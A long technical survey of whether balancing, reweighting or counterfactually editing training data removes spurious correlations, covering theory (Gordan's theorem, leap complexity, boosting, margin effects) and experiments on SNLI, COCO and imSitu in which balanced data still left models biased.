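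When an evenly split label over n features is written as an XOR of ANDs, the length of the balanced combinations plus the number of features in the largest AND can be at most n − 1, except for parity and its relatives. With twenty features and balance up to combinations of fifteen, no AND can involve more than four features. Balancing longer combinations therefore pushes the label towards parity, which few questions about language resemble.

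Many functions are immune at more moderate orders. *A Lower Bound on the Number of Boolean Functions* (2019) shows that the number of evenly split functions immune of order n/2 is at least about n raised to the power 2^(n/2 − 2) for large n. Ignoring the correction terms, this bound is about 10³³³ for twenty features. These functions are still a tiny share of all functions of twenty inputs, and they may not include any task of practical interest.

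### How many combinations there are

These examples list every possible input, which no real dataset does. The 3,866 words that Serrano and colleagues balanced in SNLI form 7,471,045 pairs and about 9.6 billion triples, but SNLI has only 549,367 training examples.

If each example contained twenty different words from the list, it would contain 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. Across the dataset, the average pair would occur about 14 times, and at least 93% of the possible triples would never occur. Actual frequencies are far more uneven, because a few common pairs account for many of the occurrences.

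A combination of features that occurs only once always appears with the same label, and neither resampling nor reweighting can change that. Deleting the example would remove the combination, but every example probably contains some rare triple. The only other way to balance the combination is to write at least two new examples with the other labels, and each of those adds hundreds of other combinations.

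Skews are also harder to detect in combinations of words. In Gardner and colleagues' significance test, the threshold rises from a z of 4.96 for words to about 5.95 for 7.5 million pairs. With three labels, a pair that always has the same label must occur at least 18 times to be flagged, and a triple at least 25 times. The average pair in the calculation above occurs fewer than 18 times, so it would pass as balanced even if it predicted the label perfectly. Missing one such pair matters little, but a model can add up weak evidence from a great many of them.

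### Why low-order balance might still help

A defender of balancing can argue that a shortcut matters only if a model learns it. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, in which each step adjusts the weights in the direction that most reduces the current error. At the start of training, a single input that correlates with the label produces a much stronger signal than a combination of individually uninformative inputs. If balancing words makes the remaining shortcuts slow to learn, it may be worthwhile even though it does not remove them.

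In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained several kinds of network to compute the parity of k bits hidden among n. The networks learned to do this, but the number of training steps grew roughly as n to a power proportional to k. Accuracy stayed flat for a long time and then jumped, although the weights had been moving towards the solution throughout. Therefore, if a briefly trained probe performs at chance on a balanced dataset, some combination of features may still predict the label.

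Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, offer a more exact measure of difficulty, called the leap. (SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the basic training method, which estimates each step from a small sample of the data.) The function is first written as a sum of products, ordered so that each product adds as few new inputs as possible to those already used. The leap is the largest number of new inputs that any product adds. The table shows three functions that each depend on six of d inputs.

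| Function | Leap | Examples needed, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + … + z₁z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆ | 1 | d |
| z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆ | 3 | d² |
| z₁z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆ | 6 | d⁵ |

The top row shows a staircase function. The network first learns z₁, which correlates with the target by itself. It then needs only one new input to learn z₁z₂, and one more for each later term. Parity, in the bottom row, has no simpler terms to learn first, so the network has to discover all six inputs at once. In a simulation with 100 inputs, Abbe and colleagues used a function that added inputs in batches of one, four, four and five. The network learned the batches one after another, with plateaus in between.

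They conjecture that a function with leap L takes about d^(L−1) examples to learn, or d if L is 1, when each training step uses a fresh example. They prove this for a class of functions on normally distributed inputs, with a two-layer network and a somewhat modified training procedure.

If a label is balanced up to combinations of k features, its shortest product has at least k + 1 inputs, so its leap is at least k + 1. Balancing only single features therefore guarantees a leap of only 2, and under the conjecture, functions with leaps of 1 and 2 both take about d examples to learn, apart from logarithmic factors. Balancing pairs raises the leap to at least 3 and the number of examples to at least about d². By this measure, balancing does little to make a label harder to learn until it covers pairs of words.

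With the 3,866 words of SNLI as d, a leap of 3 would require about 15 million examples, far more than the dataset has. But real training passes over the same examples many times, and for that case Abbe and colleagues suggest d^(L/2), or about 240,000 examples, which is less than half of SNLI. These figures are only rough estimates because they ignore constant factors and assume independent inputs, which words are not.

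Quirke and Belrose tested a related idea on photographs by editing them so that all classes had the same average image, which removes everything a linear classifier could use. They then trained networks from scratch on the edited images. Every architecture learned more slowly, and making the networks wider did not cancel the effect. They measured difficulty by the total validation loss accumulated as the training set grows. On normalised images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, this total rose from 7.14 to 8.49 for a simple feedforward network, but only from 5.09 to 5.20 for ConvNeXt V2, a modern image model.

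The next edit also made the covariances equal, which balances pairs of pixels in the sense relevant to a quadratic classifier. The measure rose further for the simple network, to 11.41, but fell to 1.67 for ConvNeXt, much lower than on the unedited images. The edit used a different transformation for each class, and these transformations left traces in the higher-order statistics. The traces gave ConvNeXt a better shortcut than the one the edit had removed, and its loss dropped sharply when it learned to use them, after about 16 passes through the data. A version of the edit that treats all classes alike cannot leave such traces, but it keeps some of the pairwise information.

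### When the shortcut is itself a combination

Slower learning helps only if it slows the shortcut more than the task. In a competency problem, the task also depends on a combination of features, so removing the correlations between single features and the label may remove what a network would have learned first and built on to learn the task.

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, built a dataset in which the core feature and the spurious feature are each a function of several bits. The core feature determines the label. The spurious feature is computed from other bits and agrees with the label in a fraction λ of the examples. In one experiment, the core feature was the parity of ten bits, the spurious feature was the parity of four, and λ was 0.9. A designer who checked every combination of up to three bits would find no correlation with the label, yet the four spurious bits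 together predict it with 90% accuracy.

The network learned the spurious parity first, and learned the core parity later than it would have without the competition. Qiu and colleagues attribute the delay to a weaker training signal. Once part of the network predicts the label from the spurious bits as well as possible, the remaining errors provide a signal for the core feature that is only 4λ(1 − λ) times its original strength, which is 0.36 for λ = 0.9 and about 0.04 for λ = 0.99. Spurious features nearly as complex as the core feature also caused a delay. With unlimited fresh data, the network eventually learned the core feature even at λ = 0.99, but when data were limited, slower learning led to worse final performance.

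How much a network relies on the simpler feature also depends on the training method. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) used the same kind of data, with thresholded staircase functions in place of parities, and compared SGD with Adam, a popular method that adapts the step size for each weight. Networks trained with SGD relied heavily on the spurious feature, while those trained with Adam made more use of the core feature and did better on the test data. Results for SGD may therefore overstate the problem for models trained with Adam.

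All of these networks started from random weights. The defence is weaker for pretrained models, which may already represent useful pairs of words as single features and so not need to learn how to combine them.

### Whether a sweet spot exists

Schwartz and Stanovsky ask whether some level of balancing removes every spurious correlation and still leaves enough to learn, and whether an algorithm could find that level. They leave both questions open. They also doubt that a dataset balanced this way is desirable, because models need default assumptions when context is missing.

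Balancing all feature combinations up to a certain length can remove every shortcut and leave the task intact only if every shortcut is shorter than the shortest combination the task needs. Qiu and colleagues' dataset with two parities meets this condition. Its shortcut involves four bits and its task ten, so balancing all combinations of up to four bits would remove the shortcut without affecting the task. If the numbers were reversed, balancing would destroy the task before it reached the shortcut. Language is unlikely to meet the condition, because a sentiment model ought to learn the pair "not good" but can be misled by "very good", which is the same length.

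But a designer does not have to treat all pairs alike. Suppose someone may add both shorter and longer phrases to the original four, which Schwartz and Stanovsky's footnote rules out. They could use all eight phrases that consist of "good" or "bad" with or without "very" and with or without "not":

- **Positive:** good, very good, not bad, not very bad
- **Negative:** bad, very bad, not good, not very good

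All four words are still balanced. "Very good" now occurs once with each label, as do "very bad" and "not very". The only pairs that still predict the label are "not" with "good" and "not" with "bad", which carry the meaning the model should learn. The backwards language no longer fits the data either, because "good" by itself is positive.

This small dataset can therefore be balanced without removing too little or too much, but selecting phrases by length would not achieve this, because the harmful pairs and the necessary ones are equally long. Choosing the eight phrases required already knowing that "not" reverses a judgement and "very" does not.

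## When reweighting can balance a set of features, and what that guarantees

Writing new phrases to balance a dataset, as with the eight about "good" and "bad", takes labour and knowledge of the language. Reweighting takes less work, but suitable weights may not exist for a given dataset and list of features. A theorem Paul Gordan published in 1873 gives the exact condition for them to exist.

### The condition for balancing weights

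Suppose each label yᵢ is +1 or −1. To balance features f₁, …, f_d by reweighting is to find weights qᵢ ≥ 0 that sum to 1 and satisfy

Σᵢ qᵢ yᵢ fⱼ(xᵢ) = 0 for every feature j.

For a yes/no feature, the sum is the total weight of the positive examples that have the feature minus the total weight of the negative examples that have it. The equations do not require the two classes to have equal total weight unless the list includes a feature that equals 1 for every example.

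By Gordan's theorem, exactly one of these statements is true:

- Weights exist that satisfy all the equations.
- Coefficients λ₁, …, λ_d exist such that yᵢ(λ₁f₁(xᵢ) + … + λ_d f_d(xᵢ)) > 0 for every example.

The second statement means that some linear combination of the features predicts every label correctly. Therefore, some reweighting can balance the features exactly when they do not linearly separate the training labels.

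The two statements cannot both hold. If they did, multiplying each balancing equation by its λⱼ and adding the results would give zero, but the same total is a weighted average of the positive numbers in the second statement, so it must be positive. To see why one of the statements must hold, we can treat each example as the point yᵢf(xᵢ) in a space with one dimension per feature. Balancing weights place the weighted average of these points at the origin. If no weights do that, the points all lie strictly on one side of some flat surface through the origin, as *A Primal-Dual Convergence Analysis of Boosting* (Telgarsky, 2011) illustrates. The direction perpendicular to that surface gives the coefficients.

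Adding features makes the data easier to separate and harder to balance. Suppose every example contains some triple of words that no other example contains. Then giving each such triple a coefficient equal to its example's label separates the data.

With three or more labels, the condition for balancing is stricter. Balancing fails if each label can be given a linear score so that the correct label scores above the average across labels on every example. This is easier to achieve than scoring above every other label, so a set of features can be impossible to balance even though no linear classifier gets all the examples right.

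Gordan's theorem allows some weights to be zero, which amounts to deleting those examples. Erich Stiemke showed in 1915 that the weights can all be positive if and only if no linear combination of the features classifies at least one example correctly and none incorrectly, where a score of zero counts as neither. A single word that occurs with only one label is enough to violate this condition. Serrano and colleagues, who solved a version of these equations approximately for SNLI, dropped "recess" from their list because it never occurred with one of the labels.

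*Inequalities and alternatives* (Border, 2020) proves Stiemke's theorem by finding, for each example, balancing weights that are positive on that example, and then adding these weights together. When only some examples can have positive weight, the same addition gives balancing weights that are positive on all of those examples. Telgarsky calls them the hard core of the dataset. Balancing has to give every other example zero weight, and some linear combination of the features classifies these zero-weight examples perfectly while giving every example in the core a score of zero.

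### Ten reviews and two words

Suppose a dataset has eight positive reviews that contain "amazing" and two negative reviews that contain "not amazing". Giving each negative review a weight of 4 balances "amazing", with a total weight of 8 for each label. But the reviews containing "not" are still all negative, and they now carry half of the total weight, up from a fifth.

Both words are balanced only if every review has zero weight. The coefficients (1, −2) for "amazing" and "not" separate the labels, since they give each positive review a score of 1 and each negative review a score of 1 − 2 = −1. Balancing the words one at a time leads to the same result. "Not" occurs only in negative reviews, so balancing it gives those reviews zero weight. Among the remaining reviews, "amazing" occurs only in positive ones, so balancing it gives them zero weight too.

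A weighting can still make the imbalances smaller. The largest imbalance is minimised by putting two thirds of the weight on the positive reviews and one third on the negative ones. The imbalance is then 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 for "amazing" and −1/3 for "not". The size of these imbalances, 1/3, also measures how well the words separate the labels. If we scale the coefficients to (1/3, −2/3), so that their sizes sum to 1, every review gets a score of 1/3 in favour of its label, and no other coefficients of that total size give every review a higher score. For any separable dataset, the smallest achievable value of the largest imbalance equals the highest score that every review can reach in this way, so the more clearly a set of features separates the labels, the further every weighting stays from balance.

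Adding reviews can make balance possible. The table shows the total weight each kind of review needs after adding a positive review with "not bad", and then a negative one that just says "dull". The features are still only "amazing" and "not", but in the last column the two classes must also have equal weight.

| Kind of review | Label | Original ten | "Not bad" added | "Dull" added too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
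| "amazing" (8 reviews) | positive | impossible | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| "not amazing" (2 reviews) | negative | impossible | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| "not bad" (1 review) | positive | – | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| "dull" (1 review) | negative | – | – | 1/4 |

With eleven reviews, each word is positive exactly half of the time, as Gardner and colleagues require, but the score 3 − 2 × "amazing" − 2 × "not" still gets all eleven reviews right. It can do so because the classes are unequal, with two thirds of the weight on positive reviews, and the 3 is a constant term. Balancing the constant feature as well would require the classes to have equal weight, which makes balance impossible again until the twelfth review is added. Two of the twelve reviews then carry half the weight.

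### What exact balance guarantees

Once the equations hold, a model that can only add up the listed features learns nothing from them. Take logistic regression, the standard linear classifier that outputs probabilities. With sᵢ = Σⱼ λⱼfⱼ(xᵢ) as the score of example i, its weighted loss is

L(λ) = Σᵢ qᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢsᵢ)).

At λ = 0, the derivative of the loss with respect to λⱼ is −½ Σᵢ qᵢyᵢfⱼ(xᵢ), which is zero when feature j is balanced. If every feature is balanced, λ = 0 is a global minimum because the loss is convex. The best logistic regression then gives every feature zero weight and each example a 50% chance of being positive. If any feature is imbalanced, its derivative is nonzero, so the model can lower its loss by using that feature. Quirke and Belrose's theorem about polynomials extends the guarantee to products of features, provided that the products are balanced too.

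Approximate balance gives a weaker guarantee. If no imbalance exceeds ε, the loss can fall below log 2 ≈ 0.69 by at most ε/2 times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. This limit can be loose with thousands of features. For 3,866 words with imbalances of 0.001 and coefficients of 0.1, the limit is 0.19, more than a quarter of log 2.

A linear classifier can still beat chance accuracy when the features are exactly balanced. On the twelve reviews, the score 3 − 2 × "amazing" − 2 × "not" is wrong only about "dull", so its weighted accuracy is 75%. This is possible because balance only requires the weighted average of yᵢsᵢ to be zero, so one large error can cancel several correct scores, as with the majority vote in the parity example.

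A single numerical feature can satisfy the balancing equation and still predict the label, unlike a single yes/no feature. Suppose a feature equals yᵢ on examples carrying 99% of the weight and −99yᵢ on the rest. The feature is balanced, but its sign matches the label on 99% of the weight. Coordinates of a network's internal representation are numerical features, so balancing them guarantees less than balancing words does.

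Balancing single features does not restrict models that use interactions between them. In the twelve reviews, the label is positive exactly when one of the two words is present without the other, so a small decision tree can learn the rule perfectly.

### Boosting uses the same weights for the opposite purpose

Boosting methods build an accurate classifier out of many crude rules. AdaBoost, the best known, starts with equal weights on the examples and picks a rule that does better than chance. It then raises the weights of the examples the rule gets wrong and lowers the others, so that the rule is right on exactly half of the total weight and the next rule has to be right about something else. The final classifier is a vote of all the rules, in which better rules count more.

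AdaBoost balances one feature at a time. Kivinen and Warmuth show in *Boosting as Entropy Projection* that, of all the weights that leave the last rule at chance, it chooses those closest to the old weights in relative entropy.

On the ten reviews, AdaBoost's first rule is that "amazing" means positive, which is right eight times. AdaBoost then halves the weight of each positive review and doubles that of each negative one, so a negative review has four times the weight of a positive one, the same ratio as before. Its second rule is that "not" means negative. This rule is never wrong, so no finite update can balance "not". AdaBoost's formula shifts some weight back to the positive reviews, which then have 63% of the total, so "amazing" is unbalanced again. The third round picks "not" again, and the combined score, about 0.69 × "amazing" − 0.93 × "not", classifies all ten reviews correctly.

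Boosting aims to push the training loss towards zero. Telgarsky proves that it can do this exactly when no weighting of the data balances all the rules at once, so boosting can succeed only in the cases where reweighting fails to balance the data.

Kivinen and Warmuth also consider an update that balances all the earlier rules together, but they warn that it may have no solution. When a solution exists, repeatedly applying the AdaBoost update to the most unbalanced rule approximates it. Their bound on the number of updates needed to bring every imbalance below γ is 2 ln(m)/γ², where m is the number of examples. For the 549,367 examples in SNLI and γ = 0.01, that is about 264,000 updates, regardless of the number of features. But these imbalances are shares of the total weight, and examples containing "nobody" start with only 0.4% of it, so the word would count as balanced at that tolerance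 without any reweighting.

### Why weights lose their effect in large networks

The guarantee for logistic regression applies to fixed features. A neural network learns its own features, and modern networks usually have enough parameters to classify every training example correctly. When a network does so, its last layer is a linear classifier that separates the training labels using the features the earlier layers compute, so no reweighting can balance those features.

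Weights might still influence which of the many perfect fits the network learns. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) found that this influence fades as training continues. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 images of each, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network called dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear relationship to that number.

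Networks with different weights also agreed about individual images. On an average test image, 82% of the differently weighted models gave the same label, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point. However, this comparison favors the differently weighted models, because each was a majority vote of nine networks, which removes some of the randomness.

Linear models show why the effect fades. If some coefficients separate the data, doubling them lowers the logistic loss, so the loss never reaches a minimum and training keeps enlarging the coefficients. Their direction approaches that of the maximum-margin separator, which leaves the widest gap between the classes. Byrd and Lipton point out that this separator depends on where the examples lie and is the same for any positive weights. For the ten reviews, it is (1, −2) whether the negative reviews have a weight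 of 1, 4 or 400.

An example with weight w and a large score s in favour of its label adds about w × exp(−s) = exp(−(s − ln w)) to the loss. A weight of 256 therefore has the same effect as lowering the score by ln 256, about 5.5. This matters when scores are around 5, but hardly at all when they are in the hundreds.

The same calculation suggests which remedies should work. L2 regularization, a penalty on large coefficients, keeps the scores small and restores some of the weights' effect. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, does not penalize large coefficients, and it did not help in Byrd and Lipton's experiments. Removing examples did change the predictions, presumably because it changes which examples determine the separator.

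Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, formally explained the fading in terms of margins. Changing the weights during training does not avoid the problem either, according to *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022). ERM, or empirical risk minimization, is ordinary unweighted training.

These results apply at the end of long training runs, but many runs are short. BERT usually trains for three or four passes over the data for a new task. When Byrd and Lipton trained it to recognise paraphrases, models with extreme weights took more than 100 passes to settle. Fading may therefore explain little about a briefly fine-tuned model. The experiments also weighted whole classes instead of balancing words within them, although the argument about margins applies to any positive weights.

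Weights can help considerably early in training. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40 but not the two rare ones until step 183. With weights inversely proportional to class size, it made progress on all four together and could tell them apart by about step 70.

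They explain this with a simplified model in which the network can give each training example any internal representation. If the common classes are R times as large as the rare ones, the network takes about √R times as long to learn to tell the rare ones apart. Suitable weights make the two times equal, but training reaches the same solution with or without them. Because the simplified model leaves out the inputs, it describes how quickly a network fits its training data but can't predict how well the network will handle new examples.

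### When any perfect fit is a problem

*Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona and colleagues, 2022) proves a broader negative result, which applies to any training method that ends in a perfect fit to the training data, including reweighting. In its setting, each example is a long vector of random noise plus two signals. The core signal always indicates the correct label. The spurious signal varies between environments, such as hospitals. It agrees with the label in some environments, is absent in others, and points to the wrong label in others. The training data come from two environments, and the learner knows which environment each example came from.

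They show that for some signal strengths, and with enough dimensions, any linear classifier learned from these data that separates them by a positive margin will almost certainly do no better than chance in some environment. There is a classifier that fits the data and ignores the spurious signal, but the data do not contain enough information to identify it. With so many dimensions, a learned classifier is in effect a weighted sum of the training examples. To fit the examples from an environment where the spurious signal agrees with the label, it has to include enough of them in the sum, which also adds the spurious signal to the classifier.

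A method that does not fit every example perfectly can succeed on the same data. Wald and colleagues use half of the examples to train a separate classifier for each of the two environments. They use the other half to combine the two classifiers' scores, while requiring positive examples to have the same average score in both environments. This second stage sets only two numbers, which is too few to fit every example.

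The theorem shows that such settings exist, but not how many real datasets resemble them. Some of the cases it covers require the spurious signal to be considerably stronger than the core one. But Wald and colleagues saw a similar pattern on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. A penalty on unequal error rates between the backgrounds worked for linear classifiers with few features but stopped working at about 1,000 features, where the classifiers began to fit all the training data. In the two-stage method, the same penalty reduced the gap by 20% on average, regardless of the number of features.

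Weights also keep their effect if the part of the model being trained is too small to fit all the training data. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies this case by retraining only a network's last layer. When the whole network is trained, stopping early or adding a penalty can preserve some of the effect, but how much depends on the stopping time or the size of the penalty. Byrd and Lipton object that neither quantity is related to the imbalance the weights are supposed to correct, and they leave open how to choose either one.

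## Experiments in which balanced training data left models biased

Exactly balancing the training data stops a linear classifier from benefiting from the balanced features, but it doesn't guarantee the same for a large neural network. Between 2018 and 2023, several research groups trained networks on real data that they had balanced, or had edited in ways that should have balanced it. Most found that the networks still relied on the original correlations or did worse on others.

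### Weights for thousands of words

In 2023, Serrano and colleagues reweighted SNLI, MultiNLI, QNLI and QQP, four datasets of sentence pairs. The labels in QNLI mark whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and those in QQP mark whether two questions from the website Quora have the same meaning. A single word should not determine the label in either task, just as it should not in the inference task of SNLI and MultiNLI.

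The goal was single-feature balance, with equal total weight for every label, for all words that occur at least 100 times. Serrano and colleagues gave each example i an adjustable number zᵢ and set its weight to

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ).

This formula, called softmax, keeps all weights positive and makes them sum to 1, so an optimiser can change the zᵢ freely. The optimiser minimised the squared difference between each label's weighted share and an equal share, summed over all words and labels. Rare words count as much as common ones in that sum, so an imbalance for "nobody" counts fully even though few examples contain it.

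The table shows the average absolute difference between a label's share and its target, before and after reweighting. The last column covers 200 randomly chosen pairs of adjacent words, which the optimiser was not set to balance.

| Dataset | Words on the list | Imbalance of words | Imbalance of word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 3,866 | 0.057 → 0.040 | 0.059 → 0.122 |
| QNLI | 3,770 | 0.042 → 0.012 | 0.134 → 0.173 |
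| QQP | 4,386 | 0.154 → 0.047 | 0.215 → 0.224 |
| MultiNLI | 6,854 | 0.022 → 0.084 | – |

SNLI was still noticeably unbalanced, with an average of 0.040, which corresponds to a word whose labels split roughly 39%, 33% and 27%. The most skewed words improved more than the average word, often by a large amount. On MultiNLI the optimiser made the imbalance worse, and Serrano and colleagues left that dataset out of the rest of the experiment. They suggest that its words were too well balanced to improve. But the optimiser could have chosen equal weights, which scored 0.022, so it probably stopped at a poor solution.

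The word pairs became more skewed in all three remaining datasets, and in SNLI their imbalance doubled. Chance could explain much of this. A pair that occurs 40 times and has no real link to any label would show an average imbalance of about 0.06, or about 0.12 if unequal weights let ten of those examples dominate. The sample also included only pairs that occur at least once with every label, so it left out one-label pairs such as "nobody is", which a model would gain most from learning.

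### Usual and unusual labels

To test the trained models, Serrano and colleagues took the 50 words per label with the highest z in Gardner and colleagues' test, leaving out very common words such as "for" and "to". They put a test example containing one of these words in the usual-label group if it had the label associated with that word, and in the unusual-label group otherwise. Some examples belong to both groups, such as "The friends are sleeping", labeled contradiction, because "sleeping" is associated with contradiction and "friends" with neutral. A model that relies on the words should be more accurate on the usual-label group.

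A permutation test gives the probability that a gap at least as large as the observed one would arise if the model's errors fell at random across the two groups. Suppose there are two usual and two unusual examples, and the model gets only the two usual ones right. Two correct answers can fall among four examples in six equally likely ways, and only one puts both in the usual group, so p = 1/6.

For each dataset and weighting, they fine-tuned RoBERTa-large three times, with 15 passes over the data. They also trained an LSTM, an older kind of text network, from scratch. Its word vectors came from the same training set, so no outside text could have influenced it.

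| Model and dataset | p with equal weights | p with balancing weights |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, SNLI | 1.9×10⁻³⁵, 2.2×10⁻²³, 1.1×10⁻²³ | 3.2×10⁻¹⁴, 1.7×10⁻¹⁴, 1.2×10⁻¹⁴ |
| RoBERTa, QNLI | 0.0057, 0.024, 0.053 | 0.37, 0.76, 0.26 |
| RoBERTa, QQP | 2.4×10⁻²⁶, 2.6×10⁻²⁰, 2.3×10⁻¹⁷ | 7.6×10⁻²⁰, 5.9×10⁻⁷, 1.2×10⁻⁵ |
| LSTM, SNLI | 5.9×10⁻⁸³ | 2.0×10⁻⁷⁵ |
| LSTM, QNLI | 3.1×10⁻⁶¹ | 1.6×10⁻¹⁰ |
| LSTM, QQP | about 10⁻⁶³⁸ | about 10⁻⁷⁶² |

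The p-values for the RoBERTa models rose on SNLI and QQP, so the evidence of bias weakened, but it remained overwhelming. Serrano and colleagues write that the p-values for the LSTMs also rose, although the one for QQP fell.

The underlying gaps may be smaller than these numbers suggest, because a p-value, like z, also depends on the number of examples. If accuracy is 92% on one group and 90% on another, p is about 0.0002 with 5,000 examples per group and about 10⁻²⁸ with 50,000.

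Comparing values within a row is safer, since the test examples are the same and RoBERTa's validation accuracy changed by only about a point. Converted from p-values, the average RoBERTa gap fell from 10.7 to 7.6 standard errors on SNLI and from 9.4 to 6.0 on QQP. The accuracy gap itself therefore probably shrank by about a third, which leaves most of the bias in place.

On QNLI, where the words ended up closest to balance, the reweighted RoBERTa models showed no significant gap, but the gap was small even without reweighting. The LSTM had a large gap on QNLI, which reweighting reduced by about 60%, by the same rough conversion.

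A gap between the groups also does not prove that a model uses the words. Serrano and colleagues point out that examples with unusual labels may be of lower quality, and they offer this as one reason why a model learns little from them in training. For example, SNLI's premises describe photographs, which rarely reveal anyone's preferences, so a hypothesis with the word "favorite" should nearly always be neutral. The few that have another label may be mistakes or strange cases. The same is true in the test set, so even a model that ignored "favorite" would do worse on those examples.

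They suggest two further explanations. One is that examples with unusual labels lack variety, which extra weight does not fix. The other is that skewed word pairs "bring along" the words they contain. Fading may also have contributed, because training made 15 passes over the data, several times more than is usual for fine-tuning.

Serrano and colleagues conclude that changing the distribution of existing training data may not be enough to reduce bias in language models. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, that reweighting the data to approximately balance single words leaves much of the bias in place. It did not test exact balance, balanced pairs or newly written examples.

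### Equal numbers of men and women

Many features of images that could correlate with a label are not annotated. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, using photographs of people from two collections, COCO and imSitu. Models trained on COCO list the objects in a photograph, and models trained on imSitu name the activity. The annotations record each person as male or female.

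Wang and colleagues measured how accurately a person's gender can be predicted from the correct labels and from a trained model's outputs. They first trained a small network, the attacker, to predict gender from the correct labels alone. If plates appear more often with women, for example, the label "plate" is a clue. Dataset leakage is the attacker's accuracy on new examples, half men and half women, so 50% means that the labels reveal nothing about gender. Model leakage is the accuracy of an attacker given the trained model's outputs instead of the correct labels.

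The two figures are not directly comparable, because a model makes mistakes and random mistakes hide information. Wang and colleagues therefore flipped correct labels at random until their F1 score, which penalises both missed and false detections, matched that of the model's predictions. Amplification is model leakage minus the leakage of these flipped labels. It is positive if the model's predictions reveal more about gender than equally inaccurate predictions with purely random errors would.

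They then removed images until each object or activity appeared equally often with men and women. In COCO, where most images contain several objects, they could not reduce the largest ratio below 1.08. The table compares models trained on the original and the balanced data.

| | COCO, original | COCO, balanced | imSitu, original | imSitu, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 22,826 | 6,156 | 24,301 | 14,684 |
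| Dataset leakage | 67.7% | 53.2% | 68.3% | 54.0% |
| Leakage of degraded labels | 60.5% | 52.9% | 56.5% | 53.2% |
| Model leakage | 70.5% | 63.2% | 76.9% | 74.8% |
| Amplification (points) | 9.93 | 10.37 | 20.47 | 21.63 |
| F1 | 53.8 | 42.9 | 40.1 | 33.9 |

Balancing brought dataset leakage close to chance but did not reduce amplification. Model leakage fell by seven points on COCO and two on imSitu. Amplification stayed the same on COCO because the leakage of the degraded labels fell by about as much as model leakage.

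The balanced training sets are much smaller and the models trained on them are much less accurate, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. A milder version of the COCO experiment allowed each object to appear up to twice as often with one gender as with the other. This left 15,473 images, and F1 fell only to 52.0. Dataset leakage dropped to 56.8%, but amplification was still 9.73 points. The loss of data therefore does not seem to be the main reason that balancing failed.

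A less visible problem is that one attacker received yes/no labels while the other received the model's raw scores, which are continuous. Eighty scores can carry far more information about a photograph than eighty yes/no labels, even if the model's final answers are no more gendered than the labels. Some of the amplification may come from this difference in input. The measure also does not show whether the model makes more mistakes about women than about men.

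Wang and colleagues attribute the result to unlabeled things in the images. Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of men and women cooking, but children often appear in cooking scenes. A model may learn to associate children with cooking. If children appear with women more often across the whole dataset, the model will then predict cooking too often for women.

Another of their tests fits this explanation. They trained a model on the original COCO images with every person covered by a black box, and an attacker could still guess the gender 64% of the time. Changing the training method worked better than balancing. They added a second network that tried to detect gender in the model's internal representation, and trained the model to make that network fail. On the full COCO data, this reduced amplification from 9.93 to 4.57 points, while F1 fell only from 53.8 to 52.5.

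### Editing sentences to change the label

Pairing examples with edited versions that have a different label can also remove the correlation between the label and the words that the edit leaves unchanged. In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) studied pairs of this kind that crowd workers had made by editing SNLI examples, and found that two well-known correlations had become stronger.

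Hypotheses containing "no", "not" or "n't" were labeled contradiction more often in the counterfactual data than in the original examples. Hypotheses whose words nearly all occurred in the premise were also labeled entailment even more often than in the original examples. This is probably because editors use the same shortcuts as writers, such as inserting "not" to create a contradiction.

The negation skew affected the trained models. Joshi and He compared RoBERTa models trained on the counterfactual data with models trained on the same number of ordinary SNLI examples. On MultiNLI examples that contain a negation but are not contradictions, accuracy was 55.7% with the counterfactual data and 63.3% with the ordinary data. On a test that adds the phrase "and false is not true" to each hypothesis, accuracy was 49.6% with the counterfactual data and 57.5% with the ordinary data.

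They also identified a problem that would remain even if editors used no tricks. An edit balances every word it leaves unchanged, including useful ones. If an editor changes "two children are eating" to "two children are drinking", the word "two" appears with both labels, and a simple model learns to ignore it. The model then misses the contradiction when someone changes "two" to "three".

In a linear model with normally distributed features, training with edits produces a larger error than training without them if the edited features carry less than about 77% of the useful signal, measured by the squared distance from the origin to the class average. The exact figure depends on simplifying assumptions, including that the useful and spurious features are equally informative in the training data.

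The real edits showed the same pattern. RoBERTa models trained on edits that only inserted words reached 79.3% accuracy on other insertions, compared with 74.9% for models trained on ordinary data. On edits that changed a negation, the insertion-trained models reached only 55.0%, compared with 69.3%. Mixing more kinds of edit into a training set of fixed size improved accuracy on MultiNLI.

Stronger pretraining reduced the benefit of the edits. On MultiNLI, BERT did about equally well with counterfactual and ordinary data (60.2% and 59.7%), while RoBERTa did worse with counterfactual data (70.0% versus 73.8%). *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) had already reported that counterfactual data gave no advantage over the same amount of unedited data and sometimes made models less robust on challenging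 examples.

By 2025, language models could do the editing. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, GPT-5-mini rewrote the premise and left the hypothesis unchanged. Each whole hypothesis then occurred with two different labels, which balanced far more than single words. Word pairs that had almost always indicated one label became evenly split between two. They were still not balanced across all three labels, because the rewrites changed the label for a hypothesis with "nobody is" from contradiction to entailment, never to neutral.

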